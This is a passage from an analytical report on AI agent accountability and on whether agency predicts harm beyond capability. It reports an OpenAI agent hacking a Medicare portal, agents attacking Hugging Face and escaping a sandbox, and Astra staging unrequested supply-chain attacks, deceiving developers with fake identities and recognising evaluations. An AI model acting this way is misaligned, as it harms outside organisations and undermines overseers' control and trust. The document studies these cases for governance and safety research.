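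The comparison of AI agents with employees uses the example of negligent hiring, but it covers two different legal rules. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits as part of the job, even if the employer was careful. But software isn't a legal person, so it can't commit the wrong that this rule requires. Negligent hiring is easier to apply to software because the wrong is the employer's own carelessness in choosing or supervising it. The victim then has to prove that carelessness, which is difficult if the company holds all the records.

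Courts have tended to reject the argument that software is responsible for the harm it causes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. Under a California law in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or mostly someone else's fault.

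Deciding who answers is harder when several companies are involved. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which supplied software that employers used to screen candidates. A US judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the hiring to it. In 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver who had looked away from the road and Tesla, whose Autopilot was engaged. The jury assigned Tesla a third and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

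Legal scholars disagree about how much new law is needed. Kolt's article on governing AI agents treats liability as one of three principles, along with inclusivity and visibility. His emphasis on visibility is relevant to the problem with negligent hiring, because a victim who can't see what an agent did can't prove that anyone supervised it badly. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law give agents duties but not rights, and that developers design agents to obey the law. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law even if no person had intended it to.

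Chan and colleagues' reply holds up well in civil law, where calling a system an "agent" has not protected companies from liability. It is weaker in criminal law, because many crimes require that someone intended the act.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. One company had built the agent, chosen its task and run it, so the case shows what happens to accountability when a system has a high degree of agency but few parties are involved in building and running it.

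Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

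The material included aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The news took 97 days to reach the public.

| Period, Australian time | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
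| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, staff at Services Australia from 11 September, and the national cybersecurity centre from 15 September |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute as well |

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs for other misbehaviour and found the breach. The government's own systems had also missed it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". On 1 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person, but the breach didn't come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea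 ironiei*.

Nine days later, OpenAI e-mailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and didn't see the message for nearly 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that they told the national cybersecurity centre that day. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models under a new disclosure framework, but the Medicare breach wasn't among them. OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track", so the people with the most reason to want a public explanation may wait longest for it.

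### Who answered for the breach

OpenAI received most of the blame and accepted it. By 29 September it had apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing that Altman had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The government also received some criticism, and the minister responsible for Services Australia admitted the agency could have managed its inbox better.

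Describing the agent as acting by itself didn't protect OpenAI from blame. The company said in its first public statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used similar language, saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but he still held OpenAI responsible and complained to Altman.

The legal response was much weaker. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police received no formal complaint of a crime and opened no investigation, although several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Marles had said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. When reporters asked in November whether the company had avoided charges because it had broken no law, Albanese didn't answer directly. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce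 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

A prosecutor would have trouble proving Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires that a person intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI did either. This comes close to Matthias's responsibility gap, but only for that offence. A law against carelessness could have covered OpenAI's decision to put an agent with reduced safeguards on the open internet.

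OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon told the public hearing that he didn't think staff had used AI to write the e-mail to Services Australia. He may have been wrong, as Guardian Australia later reported, according to Antena 3, that staff had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, though people checked the final text.

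The Australian government has not fully explained itself either. On 10 November, it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but didn't release the findings. Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government should "consider" it. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

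Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and don't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent, only that the company's precautions were inadequate.

### What developers disclose beforehand

Outsiders can judge whether a developer took reasonable steps only if they know what it tested. In its first edition, *The AI Agent Index* covered 67 agents available at the end of 2024. Developers had published documentation for 70% of them and code for 49%. But only 19% had a public safety policy, 7.5% had published results from internal safety evaluations, and 9% had published results from external ones. The researchers asked developers to correct their entries, and 36% replied. Some of the others may have done tests that they didn't publish.

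Staufer, Feng and colleagues released the index's 2025 edition in February 2026. Of the 30 prominent agents it covers, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published results from outside testers. The shares with published results, 17% and 23%, are higher than in the first edition, but the 2025 edition covers fewer and better-known agents, so the increase may not reflect any improvement.

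Most of these agents also run on models from a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The firm selling an agent may therefore know little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know which tools the agent can use. Each could publish everything it knows and still leave out the combination of model and tools that causes harm.

### Agency or many hands?

Accountability can fail even when a system has little agency. Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme that averaged people's incomes, applied a fixed rule and made no plans. Lawyers, officials, ministers and an outside watchdog all had some part in its failure, and it took years to establish what they had done. In the Medicare case, the agent had far more agency, but it was always clear which company to ask.

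Agency still mattered because it removed the intention that the criminal offence requires and allowed the breach to happen without any person knowing. If an employee had hacked the portal, at least one person would have known on the first day. Nobody noticed the agent's action for 54 days, more than half of the total delay.

But much of that silence came from how OpenAI supervised its agents. Kwon said the company has since added alarms that go off when a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Because of these alarms, he said, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). This is one case, described by the company itself while it was under great pressure to report quickly, but it suggests that an agent can act on its own without its owner being unaware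 of it for months.

People caused the remaining 43 days of delay, first at OpenAI and then in the government. On the evidence so far, accountability weakens mainly because many parties share the work and no law requires them to report what they know. A system's agency makes both problems worse by reducing the number of people who witness the harm or intend it.

The hardest cases will probably involve systems with high agency that several companies helped build or deploy. Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds an agent from it, and a third switches off the safeguards and connects it to the internet. Australia's proposed offence, as described so far, applies to the company that developed the model, so it might not cover the third company, even though that company made the most dangerous decision.

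## Does agency tell us anything that capability does not?

AI companies mostly judge how dangerous a model is by its capability and don't score its agency separately. If capability already predicts harm as well as anything can, researchers gain nothing by also measuring agency.

### How capability thresholds work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches *High* when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars.

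| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
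| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

An OpenAI model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. To rate a model, testers try to find the most an attacker could get it to do. They use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and run it with the best available software. They treat the result as a lower bound because better software may come later. When OpenAI chooses the safeguards, it considers what the model might do on its own.

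OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. As part of the evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) in August. By then it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was also rewriting the framework.

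Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons too. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. These thresholds concern the help a model can give, so a chatbot that takes no action in the world could cross them.

### What became of "model autonomy"

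The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework also tracked "model autonomy". The 2025 version split this category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with its own thresholds. *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI made these last two "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds, because it did not yet understand well enough how they would lead to severe harm.

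Agency still plays a part in the remaining thresholds. One version of the Critical threshold in cybersecurity requires a model to work "without human intervention", and the other requires it to devise an attack "given only a high level desired goal". These phrases closely match directness of impact and underspecification, respectively. Whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked area, OpenAI also intends to ask for a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that does harm by itself. OpenAI has therefore stopped treating autonomy as a danger in its own right and now treats it as something that makes other dangers worse.

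### The case that agency is redundant

Planning ahead and finding a method without instructions are themselves capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. It gave models the goal of taking over the research part of the network, but no method. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

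GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. To succeed, a model had to choose its own method, pursue one goal and keep many dependent steps in order, so a single capability score seems to cover three of the four dimensions of agency. (The test is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.)

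The abilities to hack, plan and work alone also tend to rise together, so a system's score on one helps predict its scores on the others.

A system with almost no agency can also do harm by providing dangerous knowledge. A chatbot that taught novices to make a known biological weapon would reach OpenAI's High threshold even if it had no tools, memory or plan, because its users would do the planning and acting.

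The argument is weakest on directness of impact, because a system's abilities don't determine whether it needs approval before it acts. It also leaves open what a capable model will do when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI investigated this in September 2026 with simulated cybersecurity exercises. The agent faced a difficult challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to the agent's commands, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI counted how often the agent completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5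 in none.

Either capability or propensity could produce this gap, because

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of attempts that succeed

If both models tried in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, so capability would explain the whole gap. If both instead succeeded in half of their attempts, Sol would have tried in 12.6% of runs and Astra in 58.4%, so propensity would explain the whole gap.

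Astra is clearly better than Sol at attacking AISI's company network, but the two are closer on individual skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% and Sol 94% on simulated network attacks, and 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. Small differences can still matter in a long attack. A model with an 85% chance of getting each step right would complete only about 20% of ten-step attacks.

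AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities in general, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, at a higher rate than the older models. This is evidence for propensity as well, because a model can create a fake identity without being skilled enough to finish the attack.

Comparing Astra with itself under different instructions is more informative, because its skills stayed the same. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). So capability alone wasn't enough to produce the attacks.

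Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, its higher rate may partly reflect that it is better at spotting one. In that case, the test would be a poor guide to how Astra treats real software. However, OpenAI points out that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their scope.

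OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits service during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

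More capability does not always mean more misbehaviour, since Astra, the more capable model, does not have the higher rate in every row. Astra left the off-limits service alone even though it had reason to cheat, as it solved the assigned problems honestly only 1.3% of the time. But these tests also have weaknesses. OpenAI had trained Astra against cheating on other tasks, and in a simulation of its staff's coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

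Another set of AISI tests also shows no steady rise in cheating. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's very capable Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%.

A general propensity to misbehave can't explain the table either, because the ranking depends on the situation. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra was probably more inclined to start an attack and more likely to finish one. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would show how much each contributed.

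### The same model with and without approval

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues therefore want separate tests for capability and autonomy, since most existing tests only count completed tasks.

OpenAI's office tests show why the distinction between agency and capability matters. OpenAI gave models ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions in simulated e-mail, sales and other workplace software. It ran the tests with and without a policy that told the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

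| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | Unwanted outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy didn't change what the models could do, yet it cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by more than half for three of them. Sol's rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made little difference to Astra, which seldom made unauthorised transactions without it. These results suggest that reducing directness of impact can reduce harm when capability stays the same, although the policy may also have made the models more careful in general.

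Simple programs provide older evidence. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Knight Capital's order router would have failed any test of general capability, but each caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars because it could act directly and on a huge scale.

Someone who thinks capability is enough could reply that developers should test the whole deployed system instead of the model. Measured capability depends on the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. AISI has also found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured capability.

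This reply works only if "capability" has a wider meaning. If it includes a system's permissions and whether a person must approve its actions, it includes much of what Chan and colleagues call agency, and agency would be redundant only because of that wider definition.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

An agent's unrequested attack depends on three separate factors, which are what the agent can do, what it tends to do, and what its deployment gives it the opportunity to do. In AISI's July incident, the agents had the skills to target real organisations, and some were inclined to use them. The agents also had live internet access, and OpenAI reports that nobody had told them explicitly how they could and couldn't use it. Without that access, the same agents would have had no direct way to reach those organisations.

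The four dimensions of agency fall into different parts of this division:

| Dimension | Capability | Propensity | Affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | **Main part:** can it find a method? | Does it guess or ask when something is unclear? | How much do the instructions leave open? |
| Directness of impact | Can it use the tools it has? | Does it wait for approval? | **Main part:** can it act without a person's approval? |
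| Goal-directedness | Sets the limit on what it can achieve | **Main part:** how much of its ability does it use for the goal? | Is there a score or target to pursue? |
| Long-term planning | **Main part:** can it keep dependent steps in order? | Does it give up early gains for later ones? | How long can it run, and what can it keep? |

Ordinary capability tests therefore cover most of underspecification and long-term planning, but miss most of directness and goal-directedness. Researchers have had to measure those two separately.

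OpenAI's framework divides safeguards in a similar way. The company can argue that a misaligned model lacks the ability to carry out tasks by itself (capability), that the model reliably follows human values or instructions (propensity), or that oversight and restricted permissions would stop it (mostly affordances). Capability determines when OpenAI needs such an argument, but a model can be safe enough to release without being less capable.

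### Harm at high and low capability

The table below sorts real cases by the range and difficulty of what a system can do and by its overall agency across the four dimensions. The placements are judgments, and the placement of the petrol software is uncertain because its developers haven't disclosed how far ahead it plans.

| | Low agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Chatbots: three deaths followed conversations with them | OpenAI's agents: broke into Hugging Face |
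| **Low capability** | Robodebt and Knight's router: false debts and trading losses | German petrol pricing software: margins up about 15% |

OpenAI says the models involved in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model, and that all of them had reduced refusals.

All four cells contain cases of serious harm, so neither high capability nor high agency is necessary for it. The cases were included only because something went wrong, so they can't show which combination is most dangerous.

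Robodebt and Knight's router scored high on only one of the four dimensions of agency, directness. A capability test would have missed the danger, and so would an agency score that averaged the four dimensions. The two cases support measuring directness separately more than they support measuring agency as a whole.

### Do official schemes grade agency?

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk. It classes autonomous operation and long-horizon planning as capabilities, and the level of human oversight as an affordance. But developers must define their risk tiers by capability and may choose whether to add propensities, so they can follow the code without grading agency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the four risks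 the code singles out: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework devoted to such systems at the time. The paper quotes the framework's definition, under which agents usually have "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps. This definition treats agency as a matter of degree but doesn't set any levels.

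Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose a grading scheme in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An assessor rates a deployment from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the number of systems it can reach, and chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. A single rating of 3, or the highest autonomy level, puts the system in the top risk tier, which calls for controls such as third-party validation. None of the twelve dimensions measures how capable the underlying model is, so the scheme is almost the reverse of OpenAI's.

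The rule prevents an average from hiding one serious danger, but it is crude. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which runs all day without supervision, would be in the same tier as an agent that can empty a company's bank account. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average rating, but it can't change the tier, because an average above 1 requires at least one rating of 2 or more, which already takes the system out of the lowest tier.

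Liu and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper as showing that harm becomes more likely and more severe as agency rises, but Chan and colleagues argued for this link without measuring it. Liu and colleagues demonstrate their scheme with an illustrative example, which can't show whether systems in higher tiers do more harm.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Developers could use these to assess risks or decide which agents should work together. The certificates would complement capability tests, because the same model could receive different certificates in different products.

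### A test of predictive value

Agency is worth measuring if it improves predictions of harm based on capability alone. To test this, researchers could run ten models of different capability in ten deployments each, varying the permissions, approval rules, run length and detail of the instructions. They would score capability and the four dimensions of agency in advance. People who hadn't seen the scores would then record any harm.

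The researchers would fit one statistical model using capability alone and another using capability and agency. They would then use both to predict the damage done by AI models and deployments they had left out of the fitting. If adding agency didn't make these predictions more accurate, agency would be redundant for predicting damage.

Data from ordinary use would be much less informative, because the most capable models tend to get the most freedom. If capability and agency have a correlation of *r*, the number of deployments needed to separate their effects grows by a factor of about

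1 / (1 − *r*²)

If agency and capability were correlated at 0.95, researchers would need about ten times as many deployments to separate their effects as they would if the two were unrelated. They can avoid this by running an experiment in which they give some weak models wide permissions and some strong models narrow ones.

OpenAI's office tests are a small version of such an experiment, with four models and two approval rules. Someone who knew each model's average rate of unwanted outcomes, but not whether the approval policy was on, would have guessed wrong by about 4 percentage points on average, which is a lot when the overall rate is about 10%. Knowing how the company had deployed the model would therefore have helped. Someone who assumed that more capable models do more harm would have guessed less accurately, because Astra had the lowest rates.

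The comparison should also include a third statistical model that uses capability, propensity and affordance instead of the four dimensions of agency. If that model predicted best, agency would at most be a convenient summary of the three. But propensity is hard to measure in an AI system that may recognise when it is being tested. Directness is easier to check because an inspector can read a deployment's permissions and approval rules. Even so, the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July had more reach than their permissions implied.

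## Can agency unite fairness research and catastrophic-risk research?

Chan and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper for a fairness conference, but two of the dangers they described, reward hacking and the pursuit of instrumental goals, mostly concern researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI. Fairness researchers and catastrophic-risk researchers both want to keep AI from harming people, yet they often work apart and criticise each other's priorities. A shared concept of agency would help if it led them to examine the same systems or support the same safeguards.

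### What divides the two communities

Fairness researchers mostly study systems already in use, such as hiring software that favours men. Catastrophic-risk researchers study what more capable systems might do later, such as deceive their developers or resist being switched off. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the two fields AI ethics and AI safety, and describe them roughly as follows:

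| | Fairness research | Catastrophic-risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Why systems fail | They repeat and spread existing inequalities | Their designers gave them the wrong objective |
| Typical evidence | Audits that look for hidden bias | Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous failures |
| Typical remedy | Regulation, and a say for the people affected | Technical controls on the system |
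| Complaint about the other field | Speculative risks take money and attention from people harmed now | Calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on |

Auditors can check a program's recorded decisions and show that it rejected more women than men, but they can't audit a loss of control that hasn't happened. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) therefore appeals to the precautionary principle, under which developers should carefully assess a risk before taking it if the harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. The paper cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. These surveys measure opinion, so they are unlikely to persuade someone who expects evidence of actual injuries.

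Some of the criticism is blunt, such as computer scientist Timnit Gebru's Wired article "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has strongly influenced catastrophic-risk research. Sasha Luccioni, who co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues against fully autonomous agents, gave a 2023 talk titled "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think". *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere".

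### How wide is the gap?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on ethics or safety. Of these, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, 2,874 only safety keywords, and 609 contained both.

Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field. The published figures imply that the share would have been about half if authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

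However, the method makes co-authors look alike, because it determines an author's field from the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. A fairness researcher who joins a safety project therefore moves towards safety on this measure. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the authors' labels at random, but that can't correct the problem, because shuffling also removes the similarity that the method created.

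Their other comparison is more reliable. It links papers that share an author and classifies each paper by its own keywords. Of these links, 71.2% stayed within one field, again compared with about half by chance. Only 46.5% of safety papers' links led to other safety papers, and just over half of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. The division is therefore real but probably narrower than the 83.1% suggests.

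The connections between the fields seem to depend on few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. But the share was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration does not depend on where the boundary between the fields lies.

The keywords split research on agency between safety and ethics. "Agentic AI" and "loss of control" count as safety terms, while "human autonomy" and "meaningful human control" count as ethics terms. Two researchers could study the same agent's lack of an off switch and still end up in different fields because of the words they chose.

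### Agency as common ground

David Krueger, who helped set the direction of Chan and colleagues' paper, had already co-written *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing AI from causing human extinction. The agenda suggested that many principles relevant to that aim have "concrete, present-day analogues in safety and ethics", and that these could lead to collaboration. It also acknowledged neglecting many social problems with AI.

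Chan and colleagues approached the connection from the fairness side, presenting their work as a continuation of research on automated decisions. They began with delayed harms that fairness researchers had already studied, such as unfair hiring and environmental damage. They then discussed power, which they called a core theme of fairness research, and how accountability weakens when many organisations delegate decisions, before ending with reward hacking and instrumental goals. They did not list human extinction among the harms, so a reader could accept the argument without taking a position on the most disputed risk.

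Their discussion of reward hacking best shows what each field could contribute. A system in finance or health care might exploit a flaw in its objective, and its designers might release it despite knowing the danger, because other people would bear the harm. Catastrophic-risk research helps explain why the system exploits the flaw, while fairness research helps explain why the company releases the system anyway and who suffers.

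Other researchers proposed bridging the gap through different kinds of agreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), wanted researchers to be clearer about what they disagree on. They replaced the distinction between near-term and long-term research with four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), proposed that the two sides support the same policies without agreeing on the reasons. Sætra and Danaher, in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), recommended assessing particular risks separately from the politics of risk.

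Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broader idea of AI safety. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on the subject and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers on extinction. They argue that treating safety as mainly about extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

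Their review left out most preprints and the online forums where catastrophic-risk researchers publish much of their work, so it underrepresents that research. It also connects AI safety more closely with engineering than with fairness. Its search terms included "safe", "robust" and "align", and none of the eight types is discrimination.

Agency is a more specific proposal than any of these because it is a property of systems that both fields can examine. A fairness researcher worried about a wrongful debt and a catastrophic-risk researcher worried about a cyberattack could both ask whether a person approves a system's actions. They could do so without agreeing on which harm matters more.

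### Two arguments against autonomous agents

The proposal would be more convincing if researchers from the two fields reached similar conclusions about agency. Mitchell and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers need an alternative to highly capable agents because of the risk of catastrophe.

Mitchell et al. and Bengio et al. both treat autonomy or agency as a matter of degree and expect more of it to increase some risks. Both also discuss instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate goals. Mitchell et al. warn that individually safe actions could combine to do harm, and compare this to instrumental convergence. The comparison is loose, since harmless steps can combine badly without any shared intermediate goal. Instrumental convergence is central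 to Bengio et al.'s argument because it leads them to expect that a capable agent will try to preserve itself.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has all three. They therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence but have far fewer affordances and no goals. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. For example, someone might ask whether a drug lowers blood pressure and receive a probability of 70%.

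The design is meant to keep the system from choosing an answer for the effect it would have. Given the system's theories and data, each question has only one correct probability. A forecast can still change what it predicts, as when a published election forecast influences voters. Users could avoid this by asking what would happen if the system did not exist.

This is an untested plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties. A real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out its advice and reporting the result.

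Mitchell and colleagues would instead limit what a system can do without a person. They recommend clear levels of autonomy, reliable ways to override an agent, and checks that it stays within its limits. They say people should always keep some control over artificial general intelligence, but they do not oppose it as such.

The table applies each argument to three possible systems. The entries are inferences from the arguments.

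| System | Argument from ethical values | Argument from catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman agent whose user approves every action | Acceptable in principle, because a person keeps control | Dangerous, because the agent could deceive the user |
| An agent that writes and runs its own code, with a Scientist AI blocking harmful actions | Unacceptable if no person keeps control | Possibly acceptable if the Scientist AI is reliable |
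| A superhuman system that only answers questions | Low autonomy, but it may still be biased or costly to the environment | The preferred design |

The remedies differ because they reduce different dimensions of agency. Mitchell and colleagues mainly limit directness of impact, while Bengio and colleagues mainly remove goal-directedness and the long-term plans that depend on it. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) also suggests that non-agentic systems could lead to safe agents. Bengio and colleagues' written plan includes using non-agentic systems to help build superintelligence more safely. Researchers who mainly want people to keep control over decisions may not want either safe agents or superintelligence to be built.

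The two papers also point to opposite conclusions about using more computing power. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its answers would come closer to the correct probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues count the carbon emissions and water use of large models as a harm at every level of autonomy. More computing power could also favour the few companies able to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues mention that AI could concentrate power, but a non-agentic design doesn't determine who owns the system.

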